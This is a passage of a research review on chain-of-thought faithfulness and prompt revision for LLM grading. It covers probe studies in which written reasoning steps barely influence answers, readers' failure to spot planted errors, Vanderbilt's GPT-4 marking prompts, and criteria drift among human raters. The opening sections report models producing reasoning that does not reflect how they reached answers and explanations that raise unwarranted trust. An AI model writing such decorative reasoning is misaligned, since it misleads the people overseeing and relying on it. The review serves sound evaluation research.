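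The team then tested whether the models needed these steps. Cutting a trace at one of them left accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step. This is only weak evidence that the models didn't need them, because a random cut may come before the model has worked anything out. Stronger evidence comes from a second experiment, in which replacing the text of these steps barely changed accuracy (−0.2 points, p = 0.78), while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more.

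The timing measure is crude because the correct answer may appear in a trace while the model is only considering it. The method also gives little information about how a model settles on a wrong answer. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the biggest open-weight models.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a model's final answer from its internal activity. In 215 of 522 traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the probe was at least 90% confident in one answer throughout. In one of these traces, on the meaning of the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence never changed. A rater might well praise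 that trace for being thorough.

### When the written steps do matter

Boppana and colleagues found that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe instead started near chance. It improved gradually, at almost the same rate as an LLM given only DeepSeek-R1's text. The contrast between the two benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS.

Some MMLU traces also showed real changes in the model's answer. On a question about Python code, DeepSeek-R1 first favoured the answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38 the reasoning identified the version as Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer, so a rater would have been right to mark that step as important.

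*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tested how this depends on difficulty. The researchers took problems that Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model from Google, had answered correctly. They altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. An alteration could be a changed number or a confident statement that a wrong option was correct.

| Benchmark | Gemma's normal accuracy | Wrong answers after an altered step |
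|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The benchmarks differ in more than difficulty, so the team also made the same kind of numerical change in a harder type of arithmetic. There, 64.5% of answers became wrong, compared with 3.9% on GSM8K.

The labels in the table came from automatic rules and an LLM judge, and human annotators found that some were wrong. In a random sample from BIG-Bench Hard, the annotators judged that 24% of answers went wrong, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The order of the benchmarks stayed the same, with 15% on MMLU and 0% on GSM8K. The 64.5% figure is probably more reliable because those answers are whole numbers, which are easy to score, but the human sample did not include them.

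A right answer after an altered step doesn't prove that the model ignored the step, because it may have noticed and corrected the error. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion parameters gave wrong answers in only 2.7% to 16.8% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and often seemed to be correcting the error. It is uncertain how often this happened, because an LLM judge attributed anywhere from 4.0% to 89.2% of right answers to the model ignoring the step, depending on the judge's instructions. The study's two human annotators were much more consistent, giving the same label in 97.4% of their 500 cases.

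Difficulty depends on the model. A strong model may find routine exam marking easy, and ratings of its steps would then be weak evidence of how it chose the marks. Ratings are probably more informative on borderline cases. Basu and Chakraborty wrote simple reviews with one clue and mixed reviews such as "terrible acting but beautiful story". Removing a reasoning step changed Claude Opus's verdict 3% of the time on the simple reviews and 35% on the mixed ones. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 8% and 28%.

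### What readers notice

Even careful readers find it hard to tell which steps influenced a model. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people traces for easy maths problems. Participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would change a later one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Neither a science background nor more time on a question helped.

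In one problem, James runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," rather than the sentence that gave the distance. Without it, the model began its next sentence differently. So the test partly measures what affects the model's wording, which may not be what affects its answer. But it suggests that raters can't judge faithfulness just by reading.

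Readers also miss many errors of logic and fact. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a model's reasoning about moral situations shown in pictures. Each of 800 online workers read one explanation and said whether it contained an error.

| Planted error | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
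| Contradiction | 69.0% |

People who agreed with the model's verdict tended to trust it more and report fewer errors. Confident wording made readers' odds of reporting an error about 39% lower than neutral wording did. Moral questions have no agreed answer to check against, so readers might be better at detecting errors in maths or exam marking.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used questions with known answers from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates, who could follow the reasoning but would struggle to solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, as correct or incorrect. Each group had 25 people.

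According to the abstract, seeing the trace made people accept more answers, whether or not they were correct. The results support this only for correct answers, of which people accepted 75.0% with the full trace and 60.4% with no explanation. They accepted wrong answers at about the same rate either way (54.0% with the trace and 54.2% without), so the traces did some good in this experiment.

Participants' approval of a trace was only a weak sign that the answer was correct. After each problem, they said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, but they were right to accept or reject it only 55.8% of the time. The published rates imply that about 55% of the traces rated helpful led to a correct answer, compared with 44% of the others.

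Another group of participants saw explanations that a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote afterward to defend DeepSeek-R1's answers. These explanations could not show how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answers, yet participants rated 83.0% of them helpful for understanding how it had, compared with 56.5% of DeepSeek-R1's real traces.

### Better explanations of the same decisions

Choosing the prompt with the highest trace ratings may therefore improve the model's explanations without changing its decisions. For example, an instruction to write confidently could raise the ratings by making raters report fewer errors, even though the traces contain as many as before and the model still gives half marks to `pwd`.

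The closest test of this used no human raters. Basu and Chakraborty changed a prompt for judging film reviews so that DeepSeek-V3.2 also had to explain why each step was necessary. The average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but the share of steps whose removal changed the verdict rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

Another prompt had the model go through the signs of sentiment one by one. This raised the share from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. One model and 100 easy cases are too little evidence for Basu and Chakraborty's conclusion that prompting cannot create faithfulness. A prompt that adds information the model lacked, such as how many marks to deduct for a missing option, can change its decisions.

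Sometimes the user only wants a better explanation, as in the fertility study by Liu and colleagues, where the clinic had already chosen the treatment.

### Full traces and summaries

Raters often can't see the text the model worked from. The table draws on OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, Anthropic's documentation and, for Google and DeepSeek, Palod and colleagues.

| Model | What raters can see |
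|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted models | At most a summary |
| OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss | The full trace |
| Anthropic's Claude | A summary, which many models leave out by default |
| Google's Gemini | A summary |
| DeepSeek-R1 | The full trace |

Anthropic's *migration guide* explains, for instance, that Claude Opus 5 returns an empty thinking field unless developers request summaries. Vercel, a cloud company that offers access to many models, documents a similar summary option for OpenAI's models.

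A summary may leave out the step where the reasoning went wrong. A low rating could also reflect a bad summary of sound reasoning, and no change to the marking rubric would fix that.

A chain-of-thought prompt can also make these models write out steps in the reply, where raters can read all of them. But the model may already have chosen its answer in the hidden reasoning, so the visible steps may only explain that choice. A team that needs to rate the original reasoning can use an open-weight model, though the findings may not apply to a hosted one.

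### A check for the old and new prompts

The first precaution is to score answers and traces separately. If trace ratings rise and the accuracy of the answers does not, the new prompt has probably improved only the explanations. A step-alteration test can then show whether the steps have more influence on the answer than before:

1. Run both prompts on the same development cases, and include borderline ones.
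2. In each trace, find a step that should decide the answer and change it so that a different answer would follow. In the `ls` example, the altered step could say that `ls` shows hidden files too, which should raise the mark from 0.5 to 1.
3. Delete everything after that step and have the model continue from there. Asking for the answer in a new message is a weaker test, because the model can start again from the question.
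4. Have the model continue from the unaltered step as well, to see how often the answer changes by chance.
5. Have a person record whether the model followed the altered step, openly corrected it or ignored it.

The effect depends on the type of alteration. On the harder arithmetic problems that Gemma solved, changing a number made 64.5% of answers wrong, while inserting a misleading statement made only 18.6% wrong.

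Raters can learn more about the model's decision from the traces of the prompt with fewer ignored steps. If the model ignores about 20% of altered steps and there are 50 cases per prompt, the two prompts' rates need to differ by roughly 16 percentage points to stand out from chance. A high rate of followed errors is not a good sign, because the model should ideally notice a false step and correct it.

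Tuning the prompt until it does well on this one test would also be a mistake. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), training models to do better on tests that alter the text did not consistently improve their faithfulness on a test based on the models' parameters.

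## Revising the prompt by hand from the errors raters find

After raters find faults in a model's reasoning, someone has to decide which ones to fix and how to revise the prompt. The revision may add an instruction or a worked example, or make the rubric clearer. Any of these changes can also cause errors in cases the model previously got right.

*A Chain-of-Thought Prompting Approach with LLMs for Evaluating Students' Formative Assessment Responses* (Cohn, Hutchins and colleagues, 2024), from Vanderbilt University, describes this process in unusual detail. GPT-4 marked short answers that pupils wrote during a middle-school science unit on rainwater. Human raters marked the same answers to provide reference labels, and a researcher read GPT-4's reasoning to find out why its marks differed from theirs. The published scores measure how closely GPT-4's marks matched the human marks. Nobody rated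 the reasoning itself, so the scores don't show whether the explanations improved.

The pupils studied a diagram with arrows for rainfall, absorption and runoff, which is the water that flows away instead of soaking in. The diagram contained two deliberate mistakes: the runoff arrow pointed uphill, and the absorption arrow was larger than the rainfall arrow, as if the ground had soaked up more water than fell. Question 1 asked what the sizes of the arrows meant and was worth one point. Question 2 asked for two things the diagram did well, and Question 3 asked for two things to change. Questions 2 and 3 were worth four points each, two for science concepts and two for scientific reasoning.

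### From the raters' disagreements to a first prompt

The team built and revised a separate prompt for each question:

1. Two researchers independently marked a random 20% of the answers.
2. They discussed every disagreement until they settled on a mark, and noted the causes that kept coming up. They repeated this until kappa, their agreement corrected for chance, was above 0.7 for every subscore. Question 1 took two rounds, Question 2 took three and Question 3 took one. One of them then marked all the answers.
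3. They set aside 20% of the answers as a held-out test set.
4. They wrote a prompt containing the question, the rubric, an output format and four or five worked examples. Some examples came from answers on which the raters had agreed, and others from answers they had disputed.
5. GPT-4 marked the development set, which had about 43 answers for every worked example in the prompt.
6. A researcher grouped GPT-4's errors by cause and added worked examples to correct them.

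The team used disputed answers because it expected GPT-4 to have trouble where the raters did. For example, in an engineering question from a later study by the group, the rubric gave two points out of four for explaining that two designs broke the design constraints, such as the limit on cost. The raters disagreed about pupils who showed a general understanding of the constraints but did not name one, and eventually agreed to give them the two points. The rubric does not include that decision, so a model given only the rubric would not have it.

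Every worked example quoted the pupil's words, related them to the rubric and then gave the score. If the model copies this pattern, a rater can check its reasoning against the pupil's answer and the rubric.

The team also made sure that each subscore had at least one example that earned the point and one that did not. This is hard when each answer receives four subscores, because adding an example to balance one subscore changes the balance of the others.

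The process takes a lot of human marking. The researchers marked every answer by hand to evaluate the method, so GPT-4 saved them no work on these pupils' answers. Any saving would come from using the finished prompt on later classes.

### Correcting the runoff arrow

Question 3 included a concept point for noticing that the runoff arrow faced the wrong way. On the development set, GPT-4 wrongly awarded this point (false positives) more often than it wrongly withheld it (false negatives), by a ratio of 5 to 2. The prompt therefore needed to be stricter about when to award it.

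The researcher then looked for a shared cause in the reasoning. More than half of the false positives came from GPT-4 giving the point to pupils who wrote that the arrows needed to change direction, when only the runoff arrow did. This mistake was a sensible one to fix first because false positives made up five-sevenths of all the errors on this subscore, so it caused more than a third of the total.

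The team took one of the wrongly marked answers, wrote out the correct reasoning and added it to the prompt. An invented example in the same style might read:

> The student says "the arrows should go a different way". The rubric gives the point for saying that the runoff arrow points in the wrong direction. The student does not single out the runoff arrow. Score: 0.

After refinement, GPT-4's agreement with the human marks on this subscore fell from a QWK of 0.84 to 0.75 on the test set. Its agreement on the total score for Question 3 rose from 0.79 to 0.90.

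The published accuracies imply a test set of 53 answers, on which the number of wrong marks for the runoff arrow rose from four to six. Cohn and colleagues attribute the decline in accuracy to overfitting, and they may be right. After seeing an example like the one above, GPT-4 might deny the point to pupils who meant the right arrow but expressed it loosely. But a difference of two answers could easily be chance. The same revision also increased the worked examples in the Question 3 prompt from five to nine, so the corrected example was not the only change.

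The total improved because the other three subscores did, so anyone who checked only the total would have concluded that every part of the revision worked. Before refinement, GPT-4 tended to award points on different subscores for the same piece of evidence. The raters had run into this problem too, but the team had left it out of the first prompt. Addressing it during refinement largely solved it.

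### What each part of the prompt contributed

The team tested four versions of each prompt on the same held-out answers. The table shows their QWK.

| Score | Rubric only | With scored examples | With reasoning in the examples | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 arrow size | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Q2 arrow direction | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Q2 arrow direction, reasoning | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
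| Q2 arrow size | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Q2 arrow size, reasoning | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| **Q2 total** | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Q3 runoff direction | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Q3 runoff direction, reasoning | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Q3 arrow size | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Q3 arrow size, reasoning | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| **Q3 total** | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

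GPT-4 gave nine subscores to each of 53 answers, or 477 marks in total. The published accuracies imply that it got 47 of these wrong with the rubric alone, 40 with scored examples, 34 with reasoning in the examples and 22 after refinement. (The last figure matches the 22 disagreements that the team later reviewed.) Refinement therefore removed more errors than either earlier addition.

It also increased the number of worked examples from 4 to 12 for Question 1 and from 5 to 10 for Question 2. The study did not test a prompt with the same number of randomly chosen examples, so some or all of the improvement may have come from having more examples rather than from choosing them to correct errors.

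Part of the gain also only recovered what the previous step had lost. Adding reasoning to the examples lowered the Question 3 total from 0.87 to 0.79, and refinement then raised it to 0.90. For someone deciding whether to write out reasoning and refine it, the relevant gain is therefore 0.03, not 0.11. For Question 1, the best version had four scored examples and no reasoning, and it got every test answer right.

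The other subscore that fell during refinement, the reasoning point for arrow direction in Question 2, shows that QWK can mislead when few pupils earn a point. The published figures imply that only two of the 53 pupils had earned this one. Before refinement, GPT-4 gave the point to both and to five others who had not earned it. Afterwards, it gave the point to one of the two and to three others. GPT-4 made four errors instead of five, but QWK fell from 0.41 to 0.30 because it had missed one of the two pupils who earned the point. A reviser would learn more from reading those few answers than from the change in QWK.

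The remaining errors suggest that GPT-4 sometimes learned surface features of the examples. When the examples' reasoning became too detailed, it could treat the word "because" as proof that a pupil had reasoned scientifically, or any mention of "arrow size" as a correct use of the idea. It also failed to recognise "run off" as "runoff".

### One added example and general guidelines

To reduce overfitting in their next study, *CoTAL*, the Vanderbilt researchers added only one worked example during refinement, aimed at the most persistent error (Cohn, Ashwin and colleagues, 2025). They also put general guidelines in the first prompt, based on what the raters had agreed in their discussions. For example, they told GPT-4 to ignore the order in which pupils listed their rules. Unlike a worked example, a guideline like this contains no incidental wording from one pupil's answer that the model could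 copy.

The study covered three new tasks from the same science unit, with answers from 158 to 166 pupils for each. In the Rules Task, pupils wrote three rules connecting rainfall, absorption and runoff. In the Debugging Task, they looked for five errors in a computer program based on those rules. In the Engineering Task, they had to notice that a comparison of two playground designs was unfair because the designs were tested with different amounts of rain. The table gives QWK for the total score on the test set.

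| Task | Test answers | Refinement step used? | Baseline | CoTAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 32 | Yes | 0.930 | 0.968 |
| Debugging | 33 | No | 0.561 | 0.779 |
| Engineering | 32 | Yes | 0.970 | 0.965 |

The abstract reports gains of up to 38.9%, which is the relative increase on the Debugging Task, (0.779 − 0.561) / 0.561. This was the only task on which the team did not refine the prompt, because the prompt already contained a text version of the program and GPT-4 could not accept much more. The baseline also had no worked examples or written reasoning. The 38.9% therefore does not measure whether revising a prompt after reading the model's errors helps.

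The study suggests that the cases raters agreed on and the cases they disputed are both useful material for a first prompt. The baseline scores on the Debugging Task were far too high, with 19 false positives and 2 false negatives across the five subscores. With the full first prompt, GPT-4 made five fewer errors, and the number of total scores wrong by two or more points fell from six to two. The study can't show how much of this improvement came from the examples, the reasoning or the guidelines.

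The Rules Task did include refinement. Average QWK across its nine subscores rose from 0.826 to 0.916, though QWK for one subscore fell from 0.875 to 0.813. The number of wrong totals fell from 17 to 10. False positives fell from seven to one, while false negatives rose from six to seven. These results also compare the complete method with a prompt that had no examples, so they again don't show how much refinement contributed.

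On the Engineering Task, GPT-4 already agreed with the human marks almost as well as the two raters agreed with each other. The number of wrong scores fell from four to two, but QWK, which penalises large errors more heavily, fell slightly because one of the remaining errors was off by more than one point.

Cohn and colleagues credit the added example for the improvement in accuracy. GPT-4 had not connected pupils' mentions of things like "cost" and "accessible squares" with the design constraints in the rubric, and the example showed one such answer with corrected reasoning. This is the study's most direct evidence for revising from errors, but it amounts to two fewer errors in 32 answers.

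The added reasoning did not always work, even on very similar answers. Under that reasoning, a pupil who discussed trade-offs between cost, absorption and runoff should get two points. One test answer said that one design was better on cost but worse on absorption, and that the other design was the reverse. GPT-4 identified the trade-off but did not award the two points because the pupil had not named the constraints. The prompt contained no such requirement, and the raters had explicitly agreed not to impose one.

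It is also uncertain whether adding one example causes less overfitting than adding several, because the team did not test both approaches on the same task. In the 2024 study, two of nine subscores ended up lower than with only a rubric. On the Rules Task, one of nine ended up below the baseline.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may need fewer corrections. The team reports that models with built-in reasoning followed the prompt more closely and made fewer factual errors in later work, but the paper gives no figures for this comparison. These models still needed several rounds of discussion between raters, new examples and revision.

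Two teachers and 23 pupils in the 2024 study also judged GPT-4's scores and explanations for the science questions. Sixty-one percent of the pupils found the responses helpful. The pupils' most common complaint was that the explanations lacked the detail they needed to improve a wrong answer, and one asked for an example of a better answer. Others wanted the responses to be less harsh and less repetitive. Checking the scores for errors would not have revealed any of these problems. The team later used revised prompts in four classrooms and reports considerably better scoring, but again gives no figures.

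### Errors that need a different fix

A group of similar errors does not always call for another worked example. In Question 2 of the 2024 study, one pupil wrote that the arrow represented "the amount of absorption". The pupil apparently understood that an arrow's size stands for a quantity of water. But the question asked what the diagram did well, and the absorption arrow was one of its mistakes, so neither rater gave the point. GPT-4 gave the point to several answers like this.

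When the team added reasoning to correct the error, GPT-4 began to mismark other answers it had marked correctly before. The researchers eventually decided that the question and its rubric needed rewriting. The raters had taken longest to agree on this question, which was an early warning. If raters have to invent a rule to settle a case, it is better to put the rule in the rubric, where both people and the model can use it.

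Sometimes the human mark is wrong. The lead author, who had not helped create the rubric or mark the answers, reviewed the 22 disagreements between GPT-4 and the human marks and sided with GPT-4 in three. Adding an example to "correct" GPT-4 on one of those three would have taught it the raters' mistake. A reviser should therefore check the human mark before using an apparent error as an example.

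Other errors are easier to fix outside the prompt. On the Rules Task, seven of the baseline's 17 wrong totals were one point too low because GPT-4 added its subscores incorrectly. The full method reduced these addition errors to two. Adding the subscores with a spreadsheet formula would have removed all of them.

A more detailed rubric may help when the model skips steps that a human grader would take. Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Scoring Processes* that models marking science answers often took shortcuts instead of following the logic of human grading. Rubrics that spelled out that logic made the models' scores more accurate.

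Corrections also need to be general enough for every case the prompt will cover. *Curriculum Brain* (Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj, 2026) describes a system that extracted concepts and skills from school curricula and automatically rewrote its prompts after failures. The rewrites put material from individual chapters, such as "Egyptian fractions", into the prompt for all of mathematics. The team eventually cut that prompt by hand from 1,544 words to 356. A person who adds a sentence after every error can produce the same clutter, so it helps to check occasionally whether older corrections are still needed.

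### Other ways to choose which cases to correct

The Vanderbilt method requires people to mark the model's answers for the whole development set, because the researcher has to know which ones are wrong.

| Method | Cases that people work on | How people contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt method | Errors that share a cause | Write corrected reasoning |
| Active-Prompt | Questions on which the model's answers vary most | Write reasoning and answers |
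| WRVRT | The draft prompt, then its results on sample cases | Review and rewrite the prompt |
| Lightweight Expert-in-the-Loop | A small set of questions | Annotate them and explain their choices |

Early chain-of-thought prompts used examples that researchers had made up or picked at random. *Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models* (2023) proposed Active-Prompt, a method that chooses questions by how uncertain the model is about them. The model answers each training question several times, for example five. People then write reasoning for the questions with the most varied answers, and these become the worked examples in the prompt. Active-Prompt beat the other prompting methods by a large margin on several reasoning benchmarks.

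In the invented Linux exam, suppose the model marks one student's answer five times and gives 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 0. The entropy of these marks is about 1.05. Cai and colleagues used the same measure of disagreement to select problems for correction. Another answer receives 1 mark all five times, so its entropy is zero. A person selecting answers by entropy would work on the first and ignore the second. But if the second answer deserves only 0.5, the model is making a consistent mistake that this method can't detect.

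The misreading of the runoff arrow may have been a mistake of this kind, since it affected many answers in the same way. Uncertainty ranking is most useful when human marking is expensive, because people only need to mark the cases it selects. Checking a few random cases where the model is confident would catch some of the mistakes the ranking misses.

In *Applying large language models and chain-of-thought for automatic scoring*, Lee, Latif and colleagues (2024) used a procedure called WRVRT (writing, reviewing, validating, revising and testing) to develop prompts for marking pupils' science answers. One researcher wrote the prompts, and a science education researcher, an expert in language models and a doctoral student in computer science reviewed them. The team then tried the prompts on answers outside the test set and revised the prompts until further changes seemed unnecessary. They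 made three revisions, two after expert review and one after the trial.

Expert review can catch an unclear instruction before anyone spends time marking its results. The study compared six types of finished prompt on 1,650 answers that human raters had already marked. But it did not compare the prompts before and after revision, so it provides no evidence that the three revisions improved them.

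When the prompt had no worked examples, asking GPT-4 to think step by step raised its average accuracy only from 54.9% to 55.3%. Also including the question and rubric raised it to 68.3%. The researchers did not test the question and rubric without the step-by-step instruction, so most of that gain may have come from the extra information.

Hand-written reasoning needs testing because it can lower accuracy. On one task, GPT-4 scored 45.0% of the answers correctly when given four scored examples, but only 23.8% when the examples also contained a human grader's reasoning. Of the 120 middle-level answers, it scored 41 correctly with the first prompt and three with the second. Adding the question and rubric brought overall accuracy back up to 42.3%, but GPT-4 still scored only six of the middle-level answers correctly. A trial on a development set with enough middle-level answers could have revealed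 that the reasoning led GPT-4 to put them in other categories.

**Lightweight Expert-in-the-Loop.** In *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a small amount of expert time to improve a prompt for analysing a physics test with 26 multiple-choice questions about heat and temperature. For each question, a model had to identify the misconceptions that could lead students to a wrong answer, such as the belief that metals are naturally colder than other materials.

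The prompt went through four versions:

- **Version 0** asked for misconceptions without supplying a list. The model invented some and could not tell plausible student errors from random guesses.
- **Version 1** added a list of known misconceptions and asked the model how confident it was in each match. It now reported too many, often because a question merely contained a related word such as "temperature".
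- **Version 2** told the model to check that the question tested the concept, that the misconception could lead to a wrong answer, and that one of the answer options matched it.
- **Version 3** added worked examples from five physics education researchers. All five had annotated the same five questions and explained their reasoning, and they combined their annotations through discussion.

The change from version 1 to version 2 resembles the Vanderbilt method, since the team found a common error and wrote rules against it. In the final step, the experts showed how they would do the task themselves instead of rating or correcting the model's traces.

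The team evaluated the results with data from about 614 students. They fed each version's list of misconceptions into a statistical model and measured how well the model predicted which questions students would get right. They used two measures that don't depend on human ratings of the reasoning: AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfectly separating right answers from wrong ones, and the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of the predictions, where lower is better.

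For GPT-5's high-confidence matches, AUC rose from 0.715 with version 1 to 0.727 with the rules and 0.780 with the experts' examples. An existing list by human experts scored 0.717. Most of the reduction in GPT-5's RMSE came from the rules, which lowered it from 0.549 to 0.398. The experts' examples lowered it only slightly further, to 0.386. The rules lowered the error for all six models tested, while the experts' examples lowered it for three and made almost no difference for the others.

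The experts' examples may therefore help some models more than others. The clearest improvement on this measure came from rules the researchers wrote after noticing a recurring error. The reported counts suggest that the evaluation covered all 26 questions, including the five the experts had annotated. The prompt contained the experts' reasoning for those five, so the results may overstate how much the examples would help with new questions.

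## Revising without reference labels while standards change

Cohn and colleagues could count GPT-4's errors because people had already marked every answer. Most people who revise a prompt have no such marks. They read some outputs, change the prompt where something looks wrong, run it again and judge whether the results are better. Their idea of a good output may also change as they read, so they may rate later outputs higher because their standard has changed rather than because the prompt has improved.

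### Twenty people revising by eye

*Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) tested how well this works. Twenty people, nearly all graduate students, wrote prompts for GPT-4o to sort tweets about Covid into five categories, from extremely negative to extremely positive. In each round, the model labelled a sample of tweets, and the participant reviewed the labels, then revised the context, rules or example tweets in the prompt. Everyone made at least four revisions.

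The model's labels were meant to match each participant's own judgement. These judgements varied a lot, with an average kappa between participants of only 0.249. The researchers therefore had each participant label 50 new tweets by hand at the end of the session, and tested all of that person's prompts against those labels.

Mean accuracy was 0.542 for the first prompt and 0.553 after four revisions, a gain of about half a tweet in 50. Nine people's prompts improved, ten got worse and one did not change. The mean squared error, which penalises labels more the further they are from the participant's, rose slightly from 0.782 to 0.810. If anything, the test should have favoured the later prompts, because participants wrote their labels after finishing the revisions.

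Participants were nevertheless pleased with their progress. On a seven-point scale, they gave the tool an average of 6.4 for helping them improve their prompts.

The researchers also compared ways of reviewing the labels by randomly assigning participants to see 50 or 10 tweets a round, with or without the model's explanations for its labels.

| Group | People | Accuracy of first prompt | Accuracy after four revisions | People who improved |
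|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tweets a round | 10 | 0.520 | 0.536 | 6 |
| 10 tweets a round | 10 | 0.564 | 0.570 | 3 |
| Explanations shown | 8 | 0.590 | 0.563 | 2 |
| No explanations | 12 | 0.510 | 0.547 | 7 |

The groups are too small to show that people revise better after seeing more cases, though the idea is plausible. Fisher's exact test on the numbers who improved gives p ≈ 0.37 for the number of tweets and p ≈ 0.20 for explanations. In both comparisons, the group that did worse also started with higher accuracy, which left it less room to improve and more room to decline by chance. The explanation groups were also not fully random, because two participants chose not to use the explanations, one of them after the first round, and the researchers moved both to the other group.

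He and colleagues also tested for trends across the rounds. Accuracy rose significantly without explanations (p = 0.027), and squared error rose significantly with 10 tweets a round (p = 0.043). They ran eight of these tests, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

Explanations may have changed participants' views as well as the prompts. Average agreement (kappa) was 0.333 between people who saw explanations and 0.193 between people who did not. He et al. suggest that the explanations drew people towards the model's view, which would fit the evidence that both correct and incorrect explanations can persuade readers. People who did not see explanations also rewrote their rules more between rounds.

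Automatic prompt optimisation did no better than the participants with the few labels available. The researchers gave each participant's confirmed examples, about 2.5 per person after the first revision and 11 by the end, to DSPy, a toolkit that optimises prompts automatically. None of the four methods tested improved accuracy consistently. At the end of the session, the methods averaged between 0.528 and 0.535, while the participants' own prompts averaged 0.546. DSPy's makers recommend one of the four methods for 300 examples or more, so these results don't show how well DSPy works with enough data.

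He and colleagues recommend labelling 50 to 100 items before starting to revise. They suggest the software could then hide these labels and show only the accuracy, so that early decisions don't discourage people from changing their minds. They did not test this advice. Even 50 labels would reveal only large changes in accuracy, since an accuracy of 0.55 measured on 50 items has a standard error of 0.07.

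Judging by eye also requires someone who could do the task without the model. In a pilot, a participant reviewed labels for sentences from academic abstracts and agreed with nearly all of them. The researchers suspected the text was too specialised for most people to judge, so they switched to tweets.

### Feeling in control and getting better results

Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025), in *Promptimizer*, compared user-led and automatic revision. Sixteen social-media users built filters for YouTube comments, to catch either political hate speech or comments sharing experiences of food and culture. This time the participants labelled their data first, with 200 comments each: 20 for building the filter, 80 for finding its mistakes and 100 for testing it.

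Both methods started from the same filter. In the user-led version, participants revised it three times. They could pick one mistake to fix, choose from common types of mistake that a language model had summarised, or edit the description themselves. For the first two options, the model drafted several changes and the participant chose one. In the automatic version, the ProTeGi algorithm ran for three rounds using only the labels.

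| Measure | User-led | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy before revision | 0.570 | 0.570 |
| Test accuracy after revision | 0.638 | 0.630 |
| Participants who preferred it | 16 | 0 |

Final accuracy differs by less than one comment in 100, yet participants rated the user-led method as significantly better at improving their filters. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a few memorable examples, or participants' own effort, may have shaped this impression.

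The accuracy figures also need some caution, because at least one of them must be wrong. The paper reports an average F1 score of 0.756 for the user-led filters. F1 combines precision (the share of caught comments that belonged in the filter) with recall (the share of comments belonging in the filter that it caught). Average F1 can't be higher than the midpoint between average precision and average recall, but that midpoint is 0.658.

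Participants had good reasons to value control. One wanted the hate-speech filter to prioritize racism and xenophobia over comments that were merely mean. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so it would not reflect this kind of improvement. Participants also found the user-led changes easier to understand, although making them took considerable mental effort.

Both methods raised accuracy more than He and colleagues' participants did without labels. The tasks were too different to say how much the labels helped, since these filters had only two categories. But the labels let people see which cases the prompt got wrong.

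Labels can also go out of date. One participant changed some of them while revising the filter, after deciding that it should not have caught certain comments. If the test set had been labelled before then, the improved filter would be scored as wrong for letting those comments through.

### Criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this problem criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but their criteria change as they grade. The researchers observed this while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a model's outputs.

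Nine practitioners who built products with language models used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. In the standard task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them. Participants listed their criteria, marked outputs as good or bad, and saw how closely the automatic checks matched their marks. Two participants chose to grade some outputs before setting any criteria. Another later said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

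Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and some reinterpreted the criteria they had. Two participants had a rule that every item the model extracted should be a proper noun, and at first they failed any output with an exception. After seeing how often exceptions occurred, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

Another participant had a rule against hashtags. Some outputs included "#Nike" and others just "Nike", and the participant had not considered whether the name alone was acceptable. Of two other participants, one wanted the model to ignore anything that appeared as a hashtag, while the other accepted the name without the symbol.

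Several participants went back and changed earlier grades. One participant instead stayed consistent with earlier grades, twice giving an output a bad grade despite not thinking it was bad. Scores like these look stable but no longer reflect what the rater believes.

The study shows that drift happens, but not how often or how much it changes the scores. The researchers did not count the changed grades, and some changes may have had other causes. Participants using EvalGen had to give a single verdict covering all the criteria, and three found it hard to keep them all in mind.

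### Discovering a standard or adapting to the outputs

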